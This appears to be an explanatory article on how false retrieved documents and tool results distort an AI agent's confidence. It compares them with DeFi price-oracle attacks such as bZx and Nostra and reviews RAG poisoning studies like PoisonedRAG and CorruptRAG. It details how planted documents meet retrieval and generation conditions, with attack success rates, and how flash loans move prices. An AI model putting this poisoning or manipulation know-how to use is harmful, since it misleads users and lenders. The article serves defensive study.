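# How corrupted retrieval and tool sources distort an AI agent's uncertainty

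## What an agent's uncertainty is and how its sources can distort it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter, and uses what they return to choose its next step. Its confidence in an answer, or how likely it considers the answer to be right, depends partly on text that other people wrote. Someone who controls some of that text can make the agent confident in a false answer. They can also make it doubt a true one, so that it refuses to answer or keeps checking after the uncorrupted evidence has settled the question. Similar problems arose earlier in finance, where programs have traded on falsified prices, and in distributed computing, where engineers build systems out of parts that may return anything.

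### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks an agent what year a town's railway bridge opened. The model starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the tools it may call, and the question. It writes a search request, and a surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the text the model sees. Suppose the results are three passages, two with the year 1887 and one with 1878. The model then reads everything again, including the passages, and either opens one of the pages, searches again or answers. In this example, it answers "1887" and adds that it is 90% sure.

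The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on the output and puts the results into the next prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the run, so whatever it learned about the bridge in that time came from the text in its prompts. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from planted instructions, treats the tool results as the only part of that text from outside the agent's trust boundary. The developer wrote the instructions and the user wrote the question, but anyone could have written the retrieved passages.

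Many systems use a shorter version, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). As *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a program called a retriever takes the question and a store of documents and picks out a few passages, often three. The model reads the question and the passages together and returns an answer, which in *NOVA*'s set-up includes a confidence between 0% and 100%. This simple form retrieves passages only once. An agent can retrieve more, and whether it does depends partly on its uncertainty about what it has read so far.

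Statisticians usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the task itself (the town has two railway bridges, and the user did not specify which), from epistemic uncertainty, which is missing knowledge (the model never learned the date). The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) adds three sources that appear once a model acts in steps: tools that return noisy, partial or outdated results, errors that carry over from earlier steps, and claims that an agent accepts from other agents. Small error rates add up over a long run. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, a 50-step run 61%, and a 100-step run 37%. Memory can hide the problem, because an agent may store a low-confidence guess without recording its doubt and later retrieve it as fact. A false document that the agent reads early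 can therefore distort many later answers.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it to state its confidence as a number with its answer. This takes almost no extra computation and works even when the developer sees only the model's text. However, the numbers tend to be too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence also depends on how the developer words the request.

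Token probabilities are a less direct measure of uncertainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives each candidate for the next token a probability. A developer with access to these probabilities can look up the probability the model gave to its answer. Another method is to show the model its own answer and measure the probability it gives to the word "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the ten possible digits at the point where the model was about to write a digit of its confidence score, weighting each by its probability. One problem is that the model gives probabilities to specific wordings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability even though they mean the same thing.

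The developer can also run the same question several times and count how often the most common answer comes up. If eight runs out of ten give 1887, the confidence is 80%. Better versions first group answers that mean the same thing. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes, consistency alone does not guarantee correctness.

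All three readings come after the passages have entered the model's text, so a false passage can shift the stated number, the probabilities and the repeated answers alike. Repeated sampling offers little protection, because agreement across ten runs over the same forged passage mostly shows that the model reads it consistently. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that uncertainty from tools is not contained in the model's parameters, so adjusting the model alone cannot deal with it. The effect also depends on the kind of tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that web search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, while a code interpreter made it less so.

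### Calibration, ranking and abstention

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of all the answers held at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual measure of a mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of them, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

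ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead measures how well confidence ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on mathematics tasks, combining stated confidence with repeated sampling gives a higher AUROC than either alone.

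Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 of them right, and it gives 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. Its confidence is 0.10 too high in the first bin and matches its accuracy in the second, so the ECE is 0.05. For the AUROC, the 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs and ties in 1,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (800 + 500) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.62. An agent that also gets 70 right but states 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust, as Lin and colleagues point out for any constant guess.

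Abstention means declining to answer. Under a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions determine how confident an agent must be to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, the agent should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%. The first agent above would then answer 50 questions, 40 of them correctly, and the agent that always states 70% would answer none.

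Two hypothetical attacks on the first agent show that an attacker can damage either its answers or its confidence. In the first, false documents turn 20 of the correct answers it gave with 90% confidence into wrong ones, but its confidence in them stays at 90%. In the second, planted contradictions change none of its answers but lower every 90% confidence rating to 60%.

| | Answers given at the 80% threshold | Right answers among them | ECE | AUROC |
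|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sources | 50 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| False documents | 50 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Planted contradictions | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With the false documents, the AUROC falls below 0.5, which means the agent tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The planted contradictions barely change the expected calibration error (ECE), but they leave the user with nothing useful. An operator who watched only the ECE would think the contradictions were a fairly mild attack.

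### When confidence decides what happens next

In practice, an agent's confidence affects much more than whether it answers or stays silent, the only options in the table. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes a shift from agents that only abstain when unsure to agents that look for the cause of their doubt or ask questions to reduce it. FLARE, a retrieval method that Lin and colleagues describe, drafts the next sentence and runs a new search if any token in the draft falls below a set probability.

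Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a system that chooses between acting, asking the user and checking with tools. At each step, a model proposes several readings of what the user wants and estimates how likely each possible next action is under each reading. If the readings lead to different actions, the system asks the user. If the goal is clear but the next action is still in doubt, it checks the outside world. Otherwise it acts. For example, when an airline customer wants a later flight, only the customer knows how much later, while the airline's system holds the ticket rules and the free seats. The researchers also classified 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated shop and airline customers, and found that 89.1% concerned information about the world and only 10.9% information that the user had. Most of the missing information therefore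 has to come from tools, and an attacker can tamper with their results.

A forged record showing that the ticket allows changes would make rebooking look like the obvious next action, and the agent would rebook without checking further. The harm comes from overconfidence, which is confidence higher than the agent's accuracy. The agent acts on something false, and because it is confident it also stops searching, so the honest evidence that might have corrected it never enters its text. The severity of the harm depends on the action. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be.

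Conflicting records would do the opposite and keep the agent's doubt above the threshold, so it would check again, hand the case to a person, or give up. This is false uncertainty, meaning doubt, refusal or checking that the genuine evidence does not warrant. It is often the safer way to fail when the decision is a single irreversible payment. But the customer still has no flight, each extra search takes time and money, and staff who receive many needless questions may start to approve them unread. Google DeepMind researchers count such approval fatigue among the ways to attack the person behind an agent, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*.

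### The attacker, and how false evidence differs from prompt injection

The relevant attacker controls only some of what the sources return. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, call this attacker a "Man-in-the-Tool", who can influence or alter the content that tools return but has no access to the agent's internal state, system prompt or weights. The threat model in *AgentSecBench* (2026) is similar, and adds that the user's request is harmless and that the model need not be malicious.

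Zhan and colleagues rate an agent's sources as easiest to corrupt where the agent finds third-party tools through the tools' own descriptions, or where a RAG system accepts documents from users. Agents that search the web come next, since an attacker can push a page up the rankings, and closed systems with a fixed set of interfaces are the hardest to corrupt. An attacker seldom controls everything the agent reads, so some honest sources usually remain, and the effect of the attack depends heavily on whether the agent can use them.

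Prompt injection enters by the same route but works differently. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) traces it to the model's inability to reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's response, and the model may carry them out as if they came from the user. A page with the wrong opening year for the bridge is false evidence instead, and an agent that believes it is still doing what the user asked.

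Not everyone separates prompt injection from document poisoning. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection, and an injected instruction can also have effects that resemble false uncertainty, for instance when it forbids the model to use its search tool. Zhan and colleagues do separate the two, describing prompt injection as hijacking an agent's actions and document poisoning as corrupting its beliefs.

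The distinction matters most for defence. A filter that strips commands out of web pages will leave a false date untouched. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results will not help with the date either, and *RAISED* points out that some of those instructions are legitimate, such as a request to enter a code from the user's inbox. An agent also cannot simply ignore the evidence it finds, since it searched in order to learn from it. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Grounding Paradox", in which deferring to outside sources reduces a model's inventions but also exposes it to anyone who falsifies those sources.

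### What agreeing reports are worth

To call an agent overconfident or needlessly doubtful, one needs some idea of how confident the evidence entitles it to be. Bayes' rule supplies this. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

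An agent starts with even odds (1 to 1) that a claim is true. A source that is right 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, then reports that it is true. The chance of that report is 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.35 if it is false, a ratio of about 1.86. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 1.86 to 1, which is a posterior (the probability after seeing the evidence) of 0.65. If three such sources report that the claim is true, the ratio applies three times, raising the odds to about 6.4 to 1 and the posterior to about 0.865. The 0.865 depends on the reports being independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely, whether the claim is true or false.

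## Price oracles in decentralised finance: bZx in 2020 and Nostra in 2026

Lending programs on blockchains relied on outside reports, and lost money to false ones, years before language models began calling tools. These programs are part of decentralised finance (DeFi), where people borrow, lend and trade without a bank or broker by using smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared public ledger. The ledger records every transaction, so outsiders can often reconstruct an attack step by step and calculate how much the attacker gained from the false report.

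### Why a lending program needs an outside price

A DeFi lender doesn't know who its borrowers are and can't take them to court, so it protects itself by holding collateral worth more than the loan. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual requirement at 125% to 150% of the loan. At 150%, someone who deposits tokens worth $150 can borrow $100 in another currency. If the tokens fall to $120, the program lets any other trader pay off the loan and take the collateral. This is called liquidation, and it has to happen before the collateral is worth less than the loan.

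The program needs the tokens' current price for all of this and gets it from an oracle. Some oracles collect quotes from ordinary exchanges and put them on the blockchain. Others read the price from an exchange that runs on the blockchain. The lending platform Morpho lists four uses for the price: valuing collateral, calculating how much someone may borrow, triggering liquidations and setting interest rates.

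A false price can do harm whether it is too high or too low. If the oracle puts the tokens at ten times their real price, a borrower can deposit tokens worth $150, borrow $1,000 and never repay it. The lenders are left with the $150 and lose $850. If the oracle puts the tokens at a tenth of their real price, the program liquidates a borrower whose loan was sound. A simple lending program attaches no confidence level to the price and acts as if the price were certain, which has the same effect as complete overconfidence in an agent.

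The price on a blockchain exchange can be easy to move. Many of these exchanges hold a pool of two currencies and set the price by a fixed rule. The simplest rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a pool holds 10 ether (ETH) and 10 WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin, so the product is 100 and one WBTC costs one ETH. A trader who pays in 10 ETH receives 5 WBTC, because 20 × 5 is also 100. The pool now holds four ETH for every WBTC, so the quoted price of WBTC has quadrupled. A lending program that reads the price at that moment gets a figure four times too high.

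Large trades need a lot of money, but since 2020 an attacker who doesn't have it has been able to borrow it for a few seconds. The borrower must repay this kind of loan, called a flash loan, within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore runs almost no risk of default and asks for no collateral, and anyone can borrow the entire pool. By September 2020 the largest flash-loan pool, Aave, held more than $1 billion and charged a fee of 0.09%. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September of that year. Most were for ordinary business, either arbitrage (buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it costs more) or liquidations.

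### The second bZx attack

In February 2020, the lending platform bZx took its exchange rate between ETH and sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, from the exchanges Uniswap and Kyber. On 18 February, one ETH traded for 268.30 sUSD. Qin and colleagues reconstructed the events that followed, which all took place within one transaction.

The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH and spent 4,418 of it on sUSD. Some of the purchases went through Uniswap and Kyber, where they drove up the price of sUSD until one ETH bought only 106.05 sUSD on Uniswap and 108.44 on Kyber. The attacker also bought sUSD on Synthetix, where the earlier purchases had not affected the price. The purchases totalled about 1.1 million sUSD at an average of 249 per ETH, not far from the undistorted rate.

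The attacker then used the sUSD as collateral to borrow ETH from bZx. At the distorted rate, bZx required a little over 160 sUSD for each ETH and lent 6,799 ETH. At the undistorted rate, it would have lent about 2,730 ETH. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker kept 2,381 ETH, which Qin and colleagues value at about $635,000, and paid a transaction fee of $119. The collateral was worth only about 4,100 ETH, so bZx's lenders were short by about 2,700 ETH.

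bZx had in fact chosen the more cautious of its two quotes. The higher number of sUSD per ETH makes sUSD worth less, and so allows a smaller loan. If the attacker had moved only Uniswap's price, bZx would have used Kyber's 268.30 and the attack would have failed. But the same trader had moved both. The two false quotes were only about 2% apart, so a program that compared them with each other would have found nothing wrong. Qin and colleagues found that other DeFi platforms still showed 268.30, and a comparison with any of those would have exposed the error at once.

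### Nostra's two quotes

Nostra is a lending platform on Starknet, a network that settles its transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 September 2026, Nostra announced that one account had used a manipulated price to borrow roughly $3.5 million. The collateral was Nostra's own token, NSTR, and the price came from Pragma, a Starknet oracle. Rekt, a publication that investigates crypto thefts, compiles several investigators' findings in its article *Nostra* (2026).

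The security company BlockSec traced the false price to a new market in NSTR, which the attacker had created and held very little money. A small purchase there pushed the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. The quote appears to have reached Pragma through GeckoTerminal, a service that collects prices from blockchain exchanges. An independent researcher known as Sprunky decoded the prices that Pragma had recorded and found a clean quote from AVNU, a trading service, followed ten minutes and 40 seconds later by the false one. Sprunky calculated that Nostra lent at about 8,306 times the real rate, against tokens worth roughly $421.

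The NSTR market was small enough for the attacker to move the price cheaply, without a flash loan. Outside trackers valued all the NSTR in circulation that morning at about $550,000. Nostra had therefore lent more than six times that amount against a small fraction of those tokens. According to DefiLlama, the value held in Nostra's lending program fell from $3.63 million at the end of August to about $186,000 at the end of September.

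Pragma says it had warned Nostra beforehand that the NSTR feed was high-risk, according to Rekt. Nostra had already stopped lending against two other tokens in March 2025, after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted then that it had no backup price source.

According to DefiLlama's summary of Pragma's position, only two sources contributed to the price that Nostra used, and the false one was a real market price that the oracle had reported accurately, not an arithmetic mistake. Blockaid's *73% Quarantined* describes a similar attack on another blockchain, Stellar, in February 2026, in which an attacker raised the price of a thinly traded token and drained about $10.2 million from a lender whose oracle had published the inflated price. In September, according to Rekt, an attacker raised the price of the lender Tectonic's token roughly 300-fold and borrowed $120.4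 million. A search tool can mislead an agent in the same way, by accurately returning a page whose contents are false.

### The median needs a third value

Pragma's documentation shows that its published code for developers returns the median (the middle value when sorted) of the available sources by default. According to a tutorial from RareSkills, a company that trains blockchain programmers, Pragma first takes the median of all the reports about each source, and the lending program then chooses whether to combine the sources by median, mean or an average over time. Nostra had not published a post-mortem when Rekt wrote on 23 September, so the option it had chosen is uncertain. Rekt describes the result as a blend of the clean quote and the false one.

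A median of two would produce exactly that. Suppose a token is worth about $1 and an attacker can make a source report $500.

| Quotes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00, $1.01, $1.02 | $1.01 | $1.01 |
| $1.00, $1.01, $500 | $1.01 | $167.34 |
| $1.00, $500 | $250.50 | $250.50 |
| $1.00, $500, $500 | $500 | $333.67 |

If one of three quotes is false and extreme, the median is still an honest quote, so the attacker gains nothing by reporting $5 million instead of $500. Two quotes have no middle value, so the median is usually taken as their average. *Potential rounding-down precision loss when median averages two values*, a Zealynx audit finding about another oracle, describes this rule for any even number of prices. With two quotes, every $2 added to the false one raises the result by $1, without limit. In general, the median is sure to stay within the range of the honest values only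 if more than half of the values are honest, and one false quote out of two breaks that condition.

The published figures on Nostra support the account that it used a blended price. Half of $99 is $49.50, and dividing that by 8,306 gives a real price of about 0.6 cents, which agrees with BlockSec's "fraction of a cent". If Nostra had used the false quote alone, the real price would have to be about 1.2 cents. The figures can't show whether Nostra had asked for a median or a mean, because the two are the same for two values.

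RareSkills writes that the median prevents any single source from manipulating the result, which is true with three sources or more. Pragma's response includes the number of sources behind each price, so a lending program can reject a price with too few. Vesu, another lender on Starknet, takes Pragma's median and also checks how many providers contributed and how fresh the data are, according to OpenZeppelin (2025), a security company that audited its code. A second audit, ChainSecurity's *Vesu V2*, lists the number of sources and a time limit among the settings that Vesu stores for each asset. Despite these checks, wrong prices from Pragma led to the liquidation of 47 Vesu loans with about $3 million in collateral on 4 September 2026, two weeks before the Nostra attack, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026).

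A lender with only two sources has alternatives to averaging, but each has a weakness. It could value collateral at the lower quote, much as bZx did. That would have defeated the Nostra attack, but an attacker who can push one quote down could then liquidate honest borrowers. It could also refuse to lend whenever the quotes disagree, but then anyone who controls one source could stop all lending. With two sources, the lender can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is wrong. An agent has the same problem when one page dates a bridge to 1887 and another dates it to 1878.

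### Genuine signatures on false prices

On 15 July 2026 another attacker supplied false bitcoin prices to an exchange without manipulating the market. The exchange, Ostium, offers perpetual contracts, which are bets on an asset's price with no end date, and pays the winners from a shared vault of depositors' money. The attacker had unauthorised access to Ostium's computers outside the blockchain and used the false prices to drain 23.75 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar, from the vault. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), which reports the company's post-mortem, adds that the prices arrived by routes the system already recognised. Ostium found no evidence of a flaw in its smart contracts.

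The trading records in DeFi Prime's *The Ostium Exploit* show obviously false prices. The attacker opened bets on bitcoin at $5,000 and closed them near $60,000, turning a deposit of about 1,000 USDC into about 11.86 million. According to Nexus Mutual's *Real-World Assets, Real Risk*, the price reports had valid signatures but were dated in the future, and there were roughly 20 rounds of trading in five minutes.

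A digital signature shows that someone with the right key approved a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true or that the signer had any right to use the key. A whitelist of sources has the same limit. MakerDAO's *Median*, the documentation of another DeFi lender's oracle, describes a whitelist of feeds that may post prices. This keeps strangers out, but it doesn't help once an intruder controls an approved feed. Checking the contents of Ostium's reports would have been more useful, since a price dated in the future is obviously wrong and $5,000 was less than a tenth of bitcoin's market price.

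Agents can also receive data that is authentic but false. An operator might let an agent read only an official database and verify every response cryptographically. This would protect against an outsider altering the responses in transit, but not against a false entry made by someone with access to the database.

### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to average the price over time. For prices taken at equal intervals, the time-weighted average price (TWAP) is simply

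TWAP = (price 1 + price 2 + … + price n) ÷ n

Pragma chose this method for its feed on STRK, Starknet's own token, to reduce the influence of extreme outliers. A flash-loan attack begins and ends inside one transaction, so its false price may fall between two samples and never enter the average. An attacker who wants to move the average has to hold the false price for longer, while other traders can profit by trading against it.

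However, averaging only reduces the effect of a false price. If a $1 token shows $100 for one minute out of 60, the hourly average is $2.65. With an error as large as Nostra's, one bad minute would still leave the hourly average about 139 times too high. The average also lags behind real changes. If a token falls from $100 to $50 and stays there, the hourly average is still $87.50 fifteen minutes later. A lender that uses this average and requires 150% collateral would then lend up to $58.33 against a token worth $50. A longer window makes manipulation harder but increases the lag.

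Adding sources could help with Nostra's problem, but the protection has limits. In an example from the oracle network Chainlink, at least 14 of 21 computers must respond before the price changes, and the feed then takes the median of their reports. If exactly 14 respond, an attacker who controls seven computers, a third of the network, can make half of the reports false. (A limit of one third also appears in Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of systems whose parts may return anything.) Extra sources also cost money to run, and a small token may trade in only one or two places. Agreement between sources adds little if they all read the same exchange, or different exchanges whose prices one trader has moved, as happened at bZx.

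A lender can also set a liquidity floor, which means ignoring markets with too little money in them. Under the fixed-product rule, doubling the dollars in a pool halves the amount of the other currency and so quadruples its price. That takes a $10,000 purchase in a pool with $10,000 on the dollar side, and a $10 million purchase in a pool with $10 million. A floor therefore makes manipulation expensive, but it also stops people from borrowing against small or new tokens, which may have no large market anywhere. It also depends on an accurate measure of liquidity. BlockSec believes that the reported liquidity of the attacker's own market influenced GeckoTerminal's decision to use that market as a reference for NSTR.

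### Halting the market

The last common defence is to stop when a price looks wrong. Alula, a lending project on Stellar, offers an oracle that compares each new median with the last one it accepted. After a large, fast move, such as 10% within five minutes, it returns no price. A check like this would have rejected a price thousands of times higher than the one before. It would also reject a correct price during a crash, when a lender most needs to liquidate loans that are becoming undercollateralised.

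Such a halt is the financial counterpart of false uncertainty. Asymmetric Research's *All Roads Lead to Panic* describes the effects one would have had on Starknet. The company found a flaw in Pragma, since fixed, that would have let anyone switch off the main price feeds for a few cents each. Lenders could not have checked whether their loans still had enough collateral, or liquidated those that didn't. Traders could not have closed their positions, and users could not have withdrawn their money. In April 2026 about $35 million depended on Pragma's prices. An attacker would not have had to make anyone accept a false price, and Pragma would have needed a new version of its contract to repair the damage.

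Halts also limit losses, and Ostium's automated monitoring prevented further withdrawals. But halts disrupt honest users too. Ostium's traders had to wait until 23 July, eight days after the attack. Nostra's pause stopped lending, borrowing, withdrawals and liquidations, and it was still in force six days after the announcement. After the attack on Tectonic, the underlying blockchain, Cronos, returned to its state 10,961 blocks earlier. This recovered $111.2 million of the $120.4 million, according to Rekt, but a rollback also cancels the transactions other people made in the meantime.

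Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. On 10 March 2026 a misconfigured price cap at Aave caused the wrongful liquidation of 34 accounts holding about $26 million, more than seven times what Nostra lost to a thief, as The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports. Aave promised to compensate the account holders.

A middle course between accepting a price and refusing it is to publish it with a measure of uncertainty, as the oracle Pyth Network does. In one of its examples, one publisher reports bitcoin at $52,000 ± $10 and another at $53,000 ± $20, and Pyth might combine the two into $52,500 ± $500. Both publishers report high confidence, but their intervals don't overlap, so the combined interval is much wider than either. A lender could value collateral at the bottom of the combined interval, and so lend less when the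 sources disagree without stopping altogether.

An attacker can then target the width of the interval as well as the price. Pyth Network's *Feed updates* describes Pyth's current method, which takes the median report as the price and bases the interval on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the reports. Suppose eight of twelve publishers honestly report $100 and the other four falsely report $200. The median is still $100, but the middle half of the reports now runs from $100 to $200. An attacker would need to corrupt half of the publishers to move the price, but only a little over a quarter to widen the range and make the price look less certain.

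### How far the comparison with agents goes

An agent that reads three retrieved passages is much like a lending program that reads three price quotes. It acts on reports that it can't confirm on its own, and the fewer it has, the more damage one false report can do. Reports may agree because of a single cause, as they did at bZx. A rule that stops the agent whenever its sources conflict lets anyone who can plant a conflicting report stop it.

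The defences carry over less well, because most of them depend on prices being numbers. Prices can be ordered, so they have a median, and a program can measure how far a new quote is from the last. Some claims an agent retrieves are also numbers, such as the year a bridge opened, but many are not. If three pages name different writers for a song, the agent can't take a median. A deviation check needs an earlier value, which an agent doesn't have when it looks up a fact for the first time, and a time-weighted average doesn't help with a date that never changes.

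Traders can also profit from correcting a wrong price. Three days before the attack described above, another attack on bZx had left WBTC priced at 11.50 ETH on Uniswap instead of 36.55. Qin and colleagues calculate that a trader could have made about $286,000 by buying the cheap WBTC with ETH, which would also have corrected the price. Correcting a false page about a railway bridge brings no such profit, so the page may stay up for years. Even in finance, the correction came too late for the lenders, because a flash-loan attack is over before anyone else can trade.

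An agent could check whether a price is plausible, which the lending programs could not do. Nostra's program followed a fixed formula that did not compare the $3.5 million loan with the value of the token's whole circulating supply, about $550,000. An agent could look up that figure and realise that the price was absurd. But an attacker can also exploit the agent's ability to read by giving it a false document that explains why a surprising number is right, which a price feed cannot do.

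## False documents in search results: PoisonedRAG and the BBC hoax

A price oracle usually reads from sources that someone chose in advance, while a retrieval system picks sources anew for every question, often from millions of documents, based on how well they match the question. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed without controlling a trusted feed, by getting one suitable false document into the collection, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page or putting up a website.

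### Two conditions for a false document

Much of the research on such attacks builds on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which argued that a false document has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the document when someone asks the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that a model that reads the document gives the answer the attacker chose.

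Most retrievers work by comparing lists of numbers. A program turns the question into such a list, called an embedding, and does the same for every text in the database. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The retriever then scores each text:

score of a text = similarity(embedding of the question, embedding of the text)

The model receives the texts with the highest scores, often the top five. The score measures relevance, not truth. A page that dates the railway bridge to 1878 is as relevant to the question as one that dates it to 1887.

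An attack that meets only one of the conditions succeeds less often. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Zou and colleagues tried texts that matched the questions perfectly but didn't support a false answer. The retriever returned all of them, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that stated the false answer but weren't adapted to the retriever made up about half of the retrieved results and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts that met both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

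### Five texts among millions

The attacker in these experiments could add texts to the database but could not read it, and could not send questions to the model. In the harder version of the task, the attacker knew nothing about the retriever either. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three question sets, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and added five false texts per question. The system retrieved five passages at a time. They measured the attack success rate (ASR):

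ASR = questions answered with the attacker's answer ÷ questions attacked

With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, and an attacker who didn't know the retriever, the results were as follows.

| Question set | Texts in the database | Right answers before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

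Across eight models, the attack success rate in this version never fell below 88%. The scoring was slightly generous because it counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer, even if the reply rejected it. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions replies by hand, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%, and the other models they checked also stayed close to their original figures. The rate also doesn't measure how confident the models were in their false answers.

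For any one question in the Natural Questions database, the false texts made up about one text in 536,000. But the retriever passed only five texts to the model, and on average 4.8 of those were false. It had correctly discarded almost all the genuine texts because they were about other subjects. Adding another million such texts would have made no difference. The attacker only has to outrank the texts that compete for the same five places, and for most questions there are few of them.

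The attack became less successful when Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve more than five passages, because there were only five false texts to find and the remaining passages were clean.

### When true passages compete

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that PoisonedRAG works only if the false texts outnumber the passages that support the right answer. They looked at the five passages that an unattacked system retrieved for each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most questions, fewer than three of the passages supported the right answer, so five planted texts were sure to outnumber those that did. They considered it unrealistic to plant five texts for every question, because this takes a lot of effort and makes detection more likely.

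The CorruptRAG attack uses one false text per question. The CorruptRAG paper reports that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks on three question sets, and that the defences tested did not stop it. A median of three prices withstands a single false report, but when a language model reads several passages, one persuasive false passage can outweigh several that merely state the right answer.

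A larger study gives more reason to think that accurate text helps against poisoning. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on five standard question sets and on two expanded versions of each, which add texts that support the right answer and closely match the question. The table gives PoisonedRAG's success rate when the attacker doesn't know the retriever.

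| Question set | Standard | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |

The additional texts displaced false ones from the retrieved passages. The benchmark measures this with an F1 score, which is 1 when the retriever returns all the false texts and nothing else. On Natural Questions, the score fell from 0.96 with the standard set to 0.19 with the large expansion, while the share of questions the system answered correctly under attack rose from 27% to 89%.

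Even the 62% on the standard set is far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same attack and question set. The benchmark used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers, while Zou and colleagues searched the replies for a string of words, which may account for part of the gap. The gap is large enough to warrant some caution about any single published success rate.

Honest text did not defeat every attack, since one variant of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 12% to 44% of the questions in the large expansions. The benchmark also complicates the finding that retrieving more passages helps. On the standard Natural Questions set, most attacks remained highly effective however many passages the system retrieved. On the expanded sets, retrieving more passages brought in more false texts without making the attacks more successful. Perhaps the extra passages must contain the right answer to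 help, not merely be clean.

In the benchmark, agents resisted attacks no better than simpler systems. Existing attacks worked on agents with little or no change, because agents that retrieve documents depend on the same kind of retriever. Attacks were much less successful against systems that decide for each question whether to search. When such a system answers from the model's own memory, false documents in the search results can't mislead it, but it also misses any useful information the search might have found.

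### What real pipelines do to false documents

A working RAG system usually splits a document into chunks of limited length and retrieves them separately. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that many published experiments used documents so short that they were never split. In a real system, a split may fall in the middle of the false text, and the retriever may then find a chunk without the part that misleads the model. Real users also word their questions in ways the attacker didn't foresee.

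Hu and colleagues tested four earlier attacks on a system that split documents into chunks of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. The best of the four succeeded 54% of the time on questions about Harry Potter, with a version of Meta's Llama 3 as the model. When the researchers reworded the questions, the attacks' success rates fell by a further 40% to 50%.

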